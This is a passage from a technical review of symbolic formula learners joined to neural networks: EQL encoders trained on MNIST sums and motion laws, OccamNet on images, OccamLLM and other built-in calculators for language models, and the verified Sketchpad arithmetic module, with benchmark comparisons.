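If people have labelled those quantities, engineers can train the encoder first and fit the formula afterwards. Joint training works without such labels. For example, a training example might contain images of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5, along with their sum, 8, but no label for either image. The encoder turns each image into a number, and the formula computes an answer from the two numbers. Training then adjusts the weights of both parts to reduce the error in that answer.

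### How the error reaches the encoder

Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the encoder's outputs for the two images, *f* the formula's answer and *y* the correct one. With the squared error *L* = (*f* − *y*)², the chain rule gives the slope for any encoder weight *θ*:

∂*L*/∂*θ* = 2(*f* − *y*) · (∂*f*/∂*z*₁ · ∂*z*₁/∂*θ* + ∂*f*/∂*z*₂ · ∂*z*₂/∂*θ*)

The first factor depends on how wrong the answer is. The slopes ∂*f*/∂*z* measure how much the formula's output changes with each input, and ∂*z*/∂*θ* comes from ordinary backpropagation through the encoder. There are two terms because the same encoder processes both images.

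Suppose the encoder outputs 2 for the image of the 3 and 5 for the image of the 5, and the formula adds them. The answer is 7 instead of 8, so the first factor is −2. A sum has a slope of 1 with respect to each input, so gradient descent raises both outputs equally, although only the first was wrong. Other training pairs correct the output for the 5. When the same 5 appears next to a digit whose output is correct, the sum is too high, and gradient descent lowers the output for the 5 again.

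Other primitives pass the error on differently:

| Primitive | Slope with respect to its inputs | What reaches the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ + *z*₂ | 1 for both | the full error, for both images |
| *z*₁ · *z*₂ | *z*₂ for the first, *z*₁ for the second | nothing for one image if the other's output is 0 |
| max(*z*₁, *z*₂) | 1 for the larger, 0 for the smaller | the error for one image only |
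| sin(2π*z*) | between −2π and 2π, with a change of sign every half unit | a push whose direction depends on the current value of *z* |
| "1 if *z* > 2, else 0" | 0 everywhere except at the jump | nothing |

Joint training by backpropagation therefore requires primitives with usable derivatives with respect to their inputs, such as those that make up the Equation Learner (EQL). OccamNet's sampling method does not need such primitives, but it sends no gradient to a network that supplies the formula's inputs.

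### Adding handwritten digits

In 2019, Kim and colleagues built the digit-adding system with an EQL network as the formula. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder was a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, and its single output unit turned each image into one number. Both parts were trained together from scratch, for 10,000 steps with a sparsity penalty on the EQL network's weights only, and for another 10,000 steps after pruning.

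One run produced the formula

*ŷ* = −1.809*z*₁ − 1.802*z*₂ + 9

This formula adds two digits, but the reader can see that only after learning what *z* stands for. The researchers plotted *z* against the true digits and got nearly a straight line, with the digit equal to about −1.788*z* + 4.519. A 3 therefore has a *z* of about 0.85 and a 5 has a *z* of about −0.27. For these two digits, the formula gives −1.54 + 0.49 + 9 = 7.95, which rounds to 8.

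The data do not determine the scale of *z*. If the encoder outputs (digit − *d*)/*c*, the formula *cz*₁ + *cz*₂ + 2*d* gives the right sum for any *d* and any nonzero *c*. A second run produced coefficients of the opposite sign, 1.565*z*₁ + 1.558*z*₂ + 9. Both formulas end in 9 because the researchers multiply the EQL's output by 9 and add 9, so that outputs from −1 to 1 correspond to sums from 0 to 18.

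A third run ended with

*ŷ* = −4.64 sin(2.22*z*₁) − 4.63 sin(2.21*z*₂) + 9

Here the encoder had learned an inverse sine of the digit, and the sines in the formula undid it, so the predicted sums were still accurate. Any one-to-one encoding of the digits works if the formula can compute its inverse. The sparsity penalty should favour a straight line, which is simpler, but training can get stuck before finding one. A reader who saw only the formula might conclude that adding digits involves trigonometry, and would need some labelled digits to correct this impression, although training needed none.

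With the first formula, the rounded answer was correct for 89.7% of pairs of training images and 90.2% of pairs of new ones. That is low for MNIST. Dugan and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier identifies 98.43% of single digits correctly, so it would get both digits right in about 97% of pairs. The difference is probably partly because Kim and colleagues' encoder has to arrange the ten digits in order along a line, while a classifier only has to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues also did not tune the encoder.

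### Sums larger than any in training

For another test, Kim and colleagues trained the system only on pairs with a sum below 15 and tested it on the rest. This leaves out ten of the hundred possible pairs, such as 9 and 8, but every digit still occurs in training. For comparison, they replaced the EQL with an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The percentages of correct sums were:

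| Images from | Network after the encoder | Sums below 15 | Sums of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training set | EQL | 92 | 87 |
| MNIST training set | ordinary | 93 | 0.8 |
| MNIST test set | EQL | 91 | 83 |
| MNIST test set | ordinary | 92 | 0.6 |

The ordinary network was slightly better within the training range but failed almost completely outside it. Always answering 15 would have been right about 40% of the time there, so the network's answers probably rarely went above 14, the largest sum in its training data.

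The EQL's formula in this test was −1.56*z*₁ − 1.56*z*₂ + 8.66. It works for unseen pairs because it adds a separate contribution from each image, and training had covered every digit. A formula like the one with the sines does the same, so it should pass this test too. Success outside the training range therefore does not show that *z* is a simple measure of the digit.

### Laws of motion with a hidden quantity

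Kim and colleagues also joined EQL networks to an encoder that takes a series of motion measurements instead of an image. In the first task, a constant force accelerates an object, and the acceleration *a* differs between recordings. The encoder takes 100 time steps and outputs one number, *z*. Two EQL networks then use *z* and the current position *u* and velocity *v* to predict the next position and velocity. The system feeds these predictions back in to predict further ahead.

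| | Next position | Next velocity |
|---|---|---|
| True law | *u* + *v* + 0.5*a* | *v* + *a* |
| Formula found | 1.002*u* + 1.002*v* − 0.475*z* | 1.002*v* − 0.918*z* − 0.102 |

Again, *z* tracks the hidden quantity on an arbitrary scale, with *a* equal to about −0.884*z* − 0.091. Part of the law is readable without knowing that scale. In the true law, the acceleration's coefficient in the position formula is half its coefficient in the velocity formula. The corresponding ratio in the formulas found is 0.475/0.918, or about 0.52.

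The second task was a mass on a spring, where the hidden quantity is the frequency *ω*. For a time step of 0.1, the simplest approximation to the law, Euler's method, gives the next velocity as *v* − 0.1*ω*²*u*. The encoder's output tracked *ω*² and not *ω*, which saves the formula a squaring. Substituting the measured relation *ω*² = −0.927*z* + 0.464 gives the formula that the EQL should find, *v* − 0.0464*u* + 0.0927*uz*. It found

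0.995*v* − 0.0492*u* + 0.084*uz* + 0.0037*vz* + 0.0133*z*²

The first three terms match. The *vz* term comes from a more exact approximation, which subtracts a further 0.005*ω*²*v* and so gives a coefficient of 0.0046. The *z*² term has no physical counterpart, and Kim and colleagues suspect it results from imperfect training. Its coefficient is more than three times that of the *vz* term, so a reader who didn't already know the law couldn't tell from the sizes which of the two terms belongs in it.

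In both tasks, the EQL system followed the true motion reasonably well for some time beyond the training period, while the ordinary network soon failed. On the spring, its error was smaller than that of Euler's method. For the spring, the researchers first trained the system to predict one step ahead, then gradually increased this to 25. If the system predicts many steps from the start, a bad formula can send the values towards infinity. If it predicts only one short step, a formula that predicts no change is almost right.

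### Joint training in 2026

*Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) describes a nearly identical training procedure, used to estimate probability distributions. An EQL trains together with other neural modules for 20,000 steps under Kim and colleagues' smoothed penalty, and for another 10,000 steps after pruning.

Random starts still matter. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) uses an EQL to find a readable correction to a model of turbulent flow. It reports 14 runs from random starts for each of three network sizes. Each size yielded three valid results, even though the largest network had twice as many one-input units per layer as the medium one.

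Researchers disagree about whether to train the two parts together. Li and colleagues, whose Weak-PDE-Net finds differential equations from scattered measurements, argue for joint training. If one network first smooths the data and a separate search then looks for the equation, errors from the smoothing carry over into the search, and the equation cannot help correct them.

*Pixel2Phys* (2026) argues that joint training on video is circular, since finding good variables requires knowing the law of motion, and finding the law requires good variables. According to the paper, such systems often reach mediocre solutions in complex scenes. It also criticises the two-step approach for relying on trained object trackers and for having difficulty with fluids, where there is no object to follow. It proposes a group of software agents that alternately refine the variables and the equations.

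Kim and colleagues largely avoided the circularity because their tasks needed only a single number per image or recording. They also describe an optional first phase with a weak penalty, which gives the encoder time to learn a useful quantity before the formula has to become short. Neither a single number nor a weak-penalty phase would clearly be enough for a video with many moving objects.

### OccamNet on images

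Dugan and colleagues tested OccamNet on images with and without an encoder. These are the accuracies in per cent, each the best of ten trials:

| Task | Training method | OccamNet | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 7, from pixels | sampling | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Three digits, from pixels | sampling | 59.6 | 81.2 |
| Minivan or porcupine, encoder frozen | sampling | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| Minivan or porcupine, encoder frozen | backpropagation | 98.1 | 97.7 |
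| Minivan or porcupine, encoder also trained | backpropagation | 97.3 | 95.4 |

In the first three rows, the baseline is HeuristicLab, a genetic-programming package. In the last two, it is an ordinary network with as many parameters as OccamNet.

For the digits, OccamNet received all 784 pixels as inputs and had to return one score per digit. One of its successful formulas for 0 and 7 contains the score

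*y*₁ = tanh(10 tanh(10(*x*₁₈,₈ + *x*₂₀,₆)))

where *x*₁₈,₈ is the pixel in row 18 and column 8, with a value between 0 and 1. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so *y*₁ passes the decision threshold of 0.5 as soon as the two pixels add up to about 0.0055. In words, the score is high if there is any ink at either point. The other score works in much the same way with five other pixels.

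A formula this explicit is easy to check. Dugan and colleagues describe the two pixels as indicative of a 7. But if rows are counted from the top, both pixels are at the lower left, where a 0 usually has ink and a 7 is usually blank, so the paper may have swapped the two digits.

The choice of primitives may explain the poor result with three digits. OccamNet had sums, minimum, maximum, tanh and sigmoid, none of which decreases when an input increases. Ink in a pixel cannot lower a score built from these functions, so the network cannot express a rule such as "a 0 is empty in the middle". HeuristicLab could express this rule because it had comparisons and a logical "not".

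### How gradients passed through OccamNet

For the photographs, Dugan and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the encoder. This widely used image network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called *features*. OccamNet used these features to compute one score for "minivan" and one for "porcupine".

The sampling method could not have trained ResNet-50. The paper states that the last two experiments backpropagated a standard classification loss through OccamNet. It does not explain how, but its settings for these two runs include no sample size, number of formulas to keep or fitness width. The primitives also changed to sums, tanh, sigmoid and the identity function, all of which have usable gradients. The runs therefore most likely used the version of OccamNet without sampling, in which each node takes a probability-weighted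 average of its candidates. Costa and colleagues wrote the network's equations this way in the earlier version of the paper.

In that version, when a feature is connected directly to the output, the slope of a score with respect to that feature is the probability of the connection. At first, each of the 2,048 features receives a tiny share of the error. As one connection becomes dominant, its feature receives nearly all of the error. When ResNet-50 is frozen, the gradient trains only OccamNet's weights. In the last experiment, the gradient continues into the encoder.

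Accuracy on the frozen features was 70.7% with sampling and 98.1% with backpropagation, but the sampling runs also used a stricter criterion for correctness. They required the right answer to score above 0.5 and the wrong answer below 0.5, while the backpropagation runs required only that the right answer score higher than the wrong one.

OccamNet's lead over the ordinary network is also small. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images for a typical class, so the tenth of the data the researchers set aside for testing would be about 260 images. All four percentages in the last two rows fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 260, with OccamNet ahead by 255 to 254 when the encoder was frozen and by 253 to 248 when it was trained. If the test set was that size, OccamNet won by one image in the first case and five in the second.

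### The rule "feature 1838 or feature 1557"

In both backpropagation experiments, OccamNet converged to the same rule:

*y*₀ = *x*₁₈₃₈ and *y*₁ = *x*₁₅₅₇

One class score is feature 1838, and the other is feature 1557. The system chooses the class whose feature is larger. Neither score requires any operation, so no rule that uses the features could be shorter. An ordinary final layer would compute two weighted sums with 2,048 weights each. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that OccamNet might be a promising replacement for the final layer of deep networks.

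The paper does not make clear whether the 98.1% was measured on this rule or on the weighted mixture from which the researchers extracted it, and the two may not perform equally well. The rule also reveals less about confidence than about the choice of class. According to the listed settings, features lie between 0 and 1, so the two scores differ by at most 1, and the standard conversion into probabilities never gives either class more than about 73%.

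Even if the rule is exactly what the system computes, it describes only the last step. Anyone who has the two numbers can predict the answer, but computing them from a photograph takes all of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. The paper does not explain what either feature responds to. The feature behind the minivan score might respond to wheels, windows or roads, and the formula would be the same in each case. If it responds to roads, the system could mistake a porcupine on a road for a minivan. To find out what the feature responds to, someone would have to examine which photographs give it a high value and how that value changes when parts of a photograph are altered.

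Training the encoder makes the rule even harder to interpret. The formula was the same in both experiments, but training changed ResNet-50's weights in the second, so feature 1838 may no longer have responded to the same things. An explanation of the feature in the frozen network would have to be checked again after such training.

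## Language models with a built-in calculator

In the photograph experiments, a large network supplied the inputs and OccamNet learned a single rule for all the pictures. In OccamLLM, ordinary code supplies the inputs, and a language model selects a new formula whenever a calculation comes up. OccamNet's sampling loss suits this arrangement because it can train a network that sets the connection weights.

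Dugan and colleagues built the system around Llama 3 8B Instruct, an openly available language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and made a second version with the 70-billion-weight Llama. They left Llama's own weights frozen, which avoids the risk that further training on arithmetic could damage the model's other abilities.

### One token, step by step

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce the next token, Llama passes the text so far through its layers, and each layer computes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. OccamLLM takes the latest token's hidden states from all the layers.

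In the apple example, five parts work together to produce the total of 6 and 7:

| Part | Input | Output | Trained for OccamLLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | the text so far | hidden states and a proposed next token | no |
| Decoder | hidden states | the weights of OccamNet | yes |
| Parser | the text so far | 6 and 7 | no, hand-written |
| OccamNet | the weights, 6 and 7 | 13 | no, the decoder sets its weights |
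| Switch | hidden states | a number from 0 to 1 | yes |

The decoder adds up the hidden states of the different layers, each multiplied by a trainable weight, and feeds the sum into a small network with two layers:

*W*⁽ⁱ⁾ = MLPᵢ(Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ) + *W*₀⁽ⁱ⁾

Here *h*ⱼ is the hidden state from Llama's layer *j*, and *W*⁽ⁱ⁾ is one layer of OccamNet's connection weights. *W*₀⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the fixed starting weights, which make all formulas about equally probable.

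The calculator in the main experiments has a single layer of ten primitives: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, power, square root, logarithm, exponential, sine and cosine. Five take two arguments and five take one, which makes 15 argument nodes. With two inputs, these nodes need 30 weights. The output node can pick any primitive or either input, which adds 12. At each token, the decoder only has to set these 42 weights, which determine the probabilities of 32 possible expression graphs. For the apples problem, it has to make 6 + 7 or 7 + 6 the most probable. The program then evaluates the most probable graph among its samples.

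The switch has the same structure as the decoder but only one output. If that output is above 0.5, the calculator's number goes into the reply; otherwise, Llama's own token goes in. The decoder and switch together have about 790,000 trainable weights, roughly one for every ten thousand in Llama.

Llama then continues from the text containing the 13, as if it had written the number itself. This sometimes led Llama to add more digits to a finished result, so the program now inserts two line breaks after every number the calculator supplies.

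In a longer reply, Llama and the calculator alternate. In one test question, 8 of 29 video games don't work and the rest sell for 73.57 each. Llama explains the steps and writes out 29 − 8 and 21 × 73.57, and the calculator fills in the results, 21 and 1544.97. Without the calculator, Llama set up the same multiplication but answered 1549.17.

The parser always supplies the most recent numbers in the text, which limits what the calculator can do. Another question says that astronomers found 100 planets in 1932 and 200 in 1933, and asks for the total between 1932 and 1933. If the calculator ran right after the question, its operands would be the two years. In the published reply, Llama first restates the problem as 100 + 200, which puts the right numbers last. Llama therefore chooses the operands by writing them down.

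### The training data

Dugan and colleagues generated their training examples from templates. A template contains a question with blanks, a range of values for each blank, and a function that computes the right answer. Some templates produce bare expressions, such as 3 + 85. The others produce word problems, and of these templates they wrote 150 with one step and adapted 40 with several.

The decoder trained on 80,000 such examples. Of these, 40% used the four basic operations, 40% used operations such as roots and logarithms, and the rest were word problems. Half of the examples placed several earlier questions and answers before the question the decoder had to answer, so that it would learn to ignore old calculations. The final answer was the only training signal, with no label for the operation.

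The switch learns when to use the calculator from 50,000 examples in which every token is labeled 0 or 1. Many of these examples came from 43 hand-written conversations, which mostly show when not to use it. The switch should leave the calculator off when Llama repeats a number, rounds one, works out a percentage or adds three numbers at once. It should also do so when Llama writes that 8 nickels are 40 pennies, because the 5 needed for the calculation never appears in the text.

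In a further experiment, the researchers trained a decoder only on numerical expressions, and it did about as well on word problems as the original. They conclude that Llama represents arithmetic in a very general way and that the decoder can read this representation. A less interesting possible explanation is that Llama usually writes out an expression like 29 − 8 before the calculator runs, in which case the decoder only has to recognise the minus sign.

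### Why the loss divides by the total reward

For each example, the program samples 1,000 formulas from OccamNet and gives each a reward *R*, which is 1 if the formula returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. The loss is

*L* = −Σ *R*(*f*) log *p*(*f*) / Σ *R*(*f*)

where *p*(*f*) is the formula's probability and both sums run over the samples. Standard REINFORCE has the same numerator but divides by the number of samples. The difference matters when correct formulas are rare.

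Let *Z* be the total probability of all formulas that give the right answer. With many samples, a step on the standard loss follows the gradient of *Z*, and a step on the normalised loss follows the gradient of log *Z*, which is 1/*Z* times the gradient of *Z*. At the start, the 32 graphs are equally probable. For 3 + 85, two of them are correct, so *Z* is 1/16 and normalising makes the gradient 16 times larger.

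That gain is modest, but it grows quickly with the size of the calculator. Dugan and colleagues also trained a two-layer version with the four basic operations, which can compute 2 · 7 + 3/2 in one go. With four inputs, such a network has 18,500 graphs. Four of them compute this expression in the intended way, since the sum and the product can each take their arguments in either order. If all graphs were equally probable, about 11 of the 50,000 samples the researchers drew would be correct. Under standard REINFORCE, the gradient from this example would be about 4,600 times weaker than under the normalised loss, so the example would contribute little to training compared with examples the decoder already gets right.

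The normalised loss can also be read as a cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories. The target is any formula that gives the right answer, weighted by the probability the network currently assigns to it. The loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on any one correct formula.

However, the decoder can earn the full reward with the wrong operation. On the example 2 + 2, multiplication and exponentiation also give 4. The order of the arguments doesn't matter either, because both are 2, so 12 of the 32 graphs earn the full reward. The example therefore teaches the decoder to avoid subtraction and cosines, but not to interpret a plus sign as addition.

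Different operations fairly often give the same answer on small numbers. For whole numbers from −10 to 10, one of the ranges in the training data, multiplication and division agree for one pair in seven. They agree whenever the second number is 1 or −1 or the first is 0. Other examples identify the operation, because only the graph for addition turns 3 and 85 into 88. By the end of training, the decoder's choices depend on which graphs gave correct answers across all the examples. But a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the system chose the right operation. A decoder that wrongly adds will get the right total for 2 bags of 2 apples each, but not for 3 bags of 4.

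### Results in 2024

Dugan and colleagues tested single operations on seven-digit whole numbers and, for functions such as sine, on decimals. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

| Operation | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with code | OccamLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 44.9 | 95.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Division | 35.3 | 38.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Sine | 7.0 | 39.3 | 100 | 100 |
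| Average of all nine operations | 14.0 | 39.5 | 99.8 | 100 |

OccamLLM made no errors on 9,000 problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, made 3 errors on 1,800 problems when it could write and run code. The whole numbers in the decoder's training data went up to only 20,000, but this did not reduce its accuracy because the decoder picks the operation and never processes the digits. The test shows that the decoder reliably recognises nine operations in prompts much like those it trained on. The perfect score is little evidence of arithmetic ability, since the calculator is ordinary software and would get these sums right anyway.

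The two-layer version was correct on 99.9% of expressions with one operation, 98.2% with two and 96.1% with three, an average of 98.1%. Llama alone averaged 58.7%. The researchers didn't train a switch for this version, so it has no results on longer texts.

Word problems are a harder test because the switch has to work in text that wasn't prepared for it. The calculator helped when the numbers were awkward. On word problems that the researchers had rewritten with larger numbers and decimals, the 8B system scored more than 40 percentage points higher than Llama alone and nearly 10 points higher than GPT-4o with code.

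On GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 79.8% for Llama alone to 68.8% with the calculator. Llama can already do most of the arithmetic in these problems, so the calculator could add little but could often interfere. Dugan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the switch. Llama often writes fractions, percentages and equations, such as "multiplying by 3/4 gives", and the switch was trained on few examples of these. Suppose Llama is multiplying 24 by 3/4 and is about to write the result. The latest two numbers in the text are 3 and 4, from which a one-layer calculator can make 12 or 0.75 but not 18. If the switch turns on then, the calculator inserts a wrong number, and Llama continues from it.

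According to the abstract of the revised paper, from September 2024, the system has a higher average than GPT-4o across the mathematical benchmarks, but this is true only of the 70B version. The 8B version averaged 85.8%, against 95.2% for GPT-4o. The 70B result also depends on the mix of tests, because two of the seven have difficult arithmetic and the researchers made one of those two themselves. They say they chose all seven before running any model on them.

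### A calculator between the layers

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) puts the calculator inside the language model, whereas OccamLLM writes its result into the text. The Integrated Gated Calculator sits after the first layer of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B and has 17 million trainable weights. It runs once per question, between the user's turn and the reply.

For a question such as "What is 324 times 87332?", the module works in three stages. A trained input network searches the question's hidden states and outputs probabilities for the possible digits at each position and for the four basic operations. The calculator takes the most probable digits and operation and computes 28,295,568. A trained output network then adds this result to the hidden states of the tokens that follow, which Llama uses to write the answer. A learned factor, called a *gate*, sets how strongly the result affects each of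 these hidden states.

The calculator passes no gradient back, so the error in Llama's reply can't train the input network. Dietz and Klakow therefore give that network its own loss, with the correct digits and operation as labels. OccamLLM needs only the final answer as a label, but it relies on a hand-written parser to find the numbers. Dietz and Klakow feed the output network the correct result during training, so it can learn before the input network is accurate.

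The module's success at reading digits out of hidden states depended on how the digits were aligned. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The fourth digit from the left is therefore always in the second group, but the group of the fourth digit from the right depends on the length of the number. When the module stored digits with the ones in a fixed place, it often failed to learn at all. It worked once Dietz and Klakow fixed the place of the leading digit instead.

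Llama with the built-in calculator got 99% right in addition, subtraction and multiplication and 98% in division on BIG-bench Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations with numbers of up to five digits. Llama with an ordinary add-on network of the same size, trained on the same 10,000 examples, got 95% in addition but only 22% in multiplication, so the gain comes from the calculator itself.

The missing one or two per cent must come from the networks around the calculator, since the calculator makes no mistakes on numbers of this size. OccamLLM avoids this kind of error by using ordinary code to read and write numbers. But the newer design doesn't have to interrupt Llama's text, so it has no switch that could misfire. When a question involves no arithmetic, the gates can stay near zero. Dietz and Klakow checked this only on questions with easily recognisable templates and left word problems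 for later, so they haven't tested the design on the kind of text that hurt OccamLLM's performance on GSM8K.

*The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a more flexible variant. A second language model runs alongside the main one and writes calls to a calculator, a logic solver or a Python interpreter. The results appear only in the second model's text and reach the main model through hidden states.

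### Sketchpad: arithmetic with a certificate

The calculators described so far are exact because a programmer wrote them. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) has the neural network do the arithmetic itself and proves that the network makes no mistakes. The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can read images, with an added module of 10.2 million trained weights.

The system works like a pupil with squared paper. A program lays out the numbers on a grid and shows the network three cells at a time, which Mohsenvand calls a *view*. To add 57 and 68, it goes through these steps:

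| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Network's output | Written on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 7 | 8 | 15 | 5, carry 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | blank | blank | 1 | 1 |

The grid now shows 125. The program moves the view and copies the network's outputs, but it does not compute any digit of the result. The network receives only the name of the operation and the three cells, not the original question or its own earlier steps.

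The guarantee depends on this restriction. When the network adds, the carry is blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Longer sums take more steps, but every step uses one of these views. If the network is right on all of them, each step leaves a correct grid for the next, so the whole sum is right. Multiplication, division, square roots and greatest common divisors need further views, 2,446 in all. The network got 12 of them right before training and all of them right afterwards. A full check takes three and a half minutes on a laptop.

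Mohsenvand proved the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but also proved that no finite set of tests is enough if the network can also read its earlier steps, as a language model does when it reasons in writing. The proof constructs a network with a small flaw whose effect grows with the length of the text. For any such set of tests, some version of this network passes them all but fails on a longer problem.

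The network scores every possible output and picks the one with the highest score. The scores vary slightly with the hardware and number format, so the correct output has to lead by enough that this variation doesn't change the choice. On the laptop, it led by at least 3.02 in every view. The network would still pick it if every score shifted by up to 1.5, and the largest shift in tests with several views processed together was 1.09. Less precise number formats can cause much larger shifts. In an earlier version of the system, storing the weights with only 4 bits each turned a lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9.

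Calculating exactly with numbers of any length is slower. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 steps of about a tenth of a second each. In a test of 200 problems, all answered correctly, a sum of up to 20 digits typically took 2 seconds and a division to ten decimal places typically took 7 seconds.

The certificate covers the network's steps, but not the program that lays out the grid or the translation of a question into a calculation. For conversations, Mohsenvand trained another version of the module to decide when to use the grid and write down what to compute. It wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of new word problems. On 1,069 GSM8K problems not used in development, accuracy was 49.1%, down from 54.9% for the unmodified model. OccamLLM also lost accuracy on this benchmark, but the cause seems to be different here. Sketchpad lost accuracy both with and without the grid, which suggests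 that the extra training harmed the model's reasoning. Setting a single number to zero turns the module off and restores the original model exactly.

### Compared with calling code

The usual alternative, in 2024 as now, is to have the language model write code for the calculation.

| | OccamLLM | Integrated Gated Calculator | Sketchpad | Calling code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per calculation | no extra tokens | no extra tokens | about 0.1 seconds per step on a laptop | dozens of tokens, plus the time to run the code |
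| Security | runs no generated code | runs no generated code | runs only its built-in procedures | depends on what the interpreter allows |
| Range | ten operations, one at a time | four operations, numbers of a fixed maximum length | whole-number arithmetic of any length, roots, simple algebra | anything a program can compute |
| Open to inspection | operation and its probability, both numbers, the switch | digits, operation, gates | every step on the grid | the program and its output |

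OccamLLM's calculator answered a single operation in the first step, while GPT-4o with code needed 54 tokens on average. This speed advantage is smaller in a word problem, because Llama still has to write out its reasoning and the calculator saves time only at the two or three places where a calculated result goes.

The security argument applies to running arbitrary code, but hardly to calling a plain calculator. *EffGen* (2026) describes a tool that accepts only expressions built from a list of more than 30 approved operations and cannot open files or run system commands. This tool is about as safe as OccamNet and offers three times as many operations.

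Writing code lets a language model do by far the widest range of calculations. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to compute medical risk scores and similar quantities. A fixed library of functions covered 22 of 55 clinical calculators, while a language model that wrote a short program from each formula could attempt all 55. Like the fixed library, OccamLLM can only use the functions it was built with. Dugan and colleagues suggest that other tools could serve as primitives, since OccamNet doesn't need their slopes, but every new tool would require new training data for the decoder and the switch.

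The methods also differ less in what a person can inspect than the label "interpretable" suggests. Dugan and colleagues count tool use as interpretable too in their own comparison. A program that computes (29 − 8) * 73.57 shows two operations and their order, while OccamLLM shows them one at a time. OccamLLM also gives the probabilities of the operations it didn't select, which a calculator call doesn't. Sketchpad has the most complete record, but a multiplication can take 56 steps, which few people would want to read. A later section discusses how much a visible operation explains about the answer.

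Each of these systems must detect when a calculation is needed. OccamLLM uses a separate switch for this, while a model with tools must generate the call itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test that isolates this decision by varying only the size of the numbers, from 20 + 20 up to products of numbers in the billions. In Mohsenvand's tests, the unmodified Qwen model with four worked examples in its prompt used the grid in only 81% of the cases that called for it, and training raised this to 99%. The switch or model that makes the decision needs training on varied text.

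### How well 2026 models calculate

OccamLLM was built to address language models' weakness at arithmetic. GPT-4o, for example, couldn't multiply two seven-digit numbers. Models became much better at this once they learned to reason in writing before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) finds that models without such reasoning still did very badly at multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation.

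Long sums remained a problem for the models of 2025. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew. In most of the errors, a model either shifted one number by a few places before adding or made a carrying mistake. It carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. GPT-5 did best when the length was a multiple of three, which matches the way it splits numbers into groups of three digits. Dietz and Klakow had run into the same difficulty when they built their calculator.

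The carrying errors appeared to be independent, with a small probability *p* of an error at each borderline column. If a sum has *n* borderline columns, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In random numbers, about 19 columns in 100 are borderline, so a model that gets one borderline column in a thousand wrong would get 98% of 100-digit sums right but only 83% of 1,000-digit sums.

Mohsenvand repeated this kind of test in October 2026 with newer models, and let them reason at length. The test had 220 problems, 20 for each length. The number of correct answers for some of the lengths, and overall, was:

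| System | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | Products of 20-digit numbers | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 0 | 7 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

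The three leading commercial models made no errors on products or on sums of up to 100 digits. Many of the failures lower in the table occurred because the model reached the 32,768-token limit before finishing. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 instead made errors in complete replies that looked just like the correct ones.

Tools remove most of these errors. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, but it still failed occasionally, either because it didn't use the code or because it copied the result wrongly. OccamLLM rules out the copying error, since the calculator's digits go straight into the text.

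The original motive for a built-in calculator has mostly disappeared for large models, which can multiply numbers far longer than anyone needs in daily life and can call a tool for the rest. Bie and colleagues expect that tools or special training could fix arithmetic, but they argue that repairing weaknesses one at a time is not a viable path to a reliable general system.

Saving tokens is still a reason to build in a calculator. A model that multiplies by reasoning uses thousands of tokens on something OccamNet does in one step, although a tool call uses only dozens. A second reason is certainty. Sketchpad's certificate guarantees that the next answer will be correct, provided that the surrounding program is correct and the calculation is the right one, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's 217 correct answers don't guarantee its next one. Few users need exact sums of a thousand digits, so at present the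 guarantee matters more as a demonstration that a trained network can be completely verified on a narrow task than for practical use.

A built-in calculator is probably still most useful in a small model that runs on a phone or laptop. Small models are still poor at arithmetic, as the last two rows of the table show, and they may also be too weak to make good use of code. In the clinical study, writing programs clearly improved the results of a model with 32 billion weights, but the gain for one with 7 billion, about the size of the Llama model in OccamLLM, could have been due to chance. For everyday questions, though, OccamLLM would first need a better switch, because on GSM8K the small model answered fewer questions correctly with the calculator than without it.

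## Logical rules inside a network, and whether the symbols mean what they say

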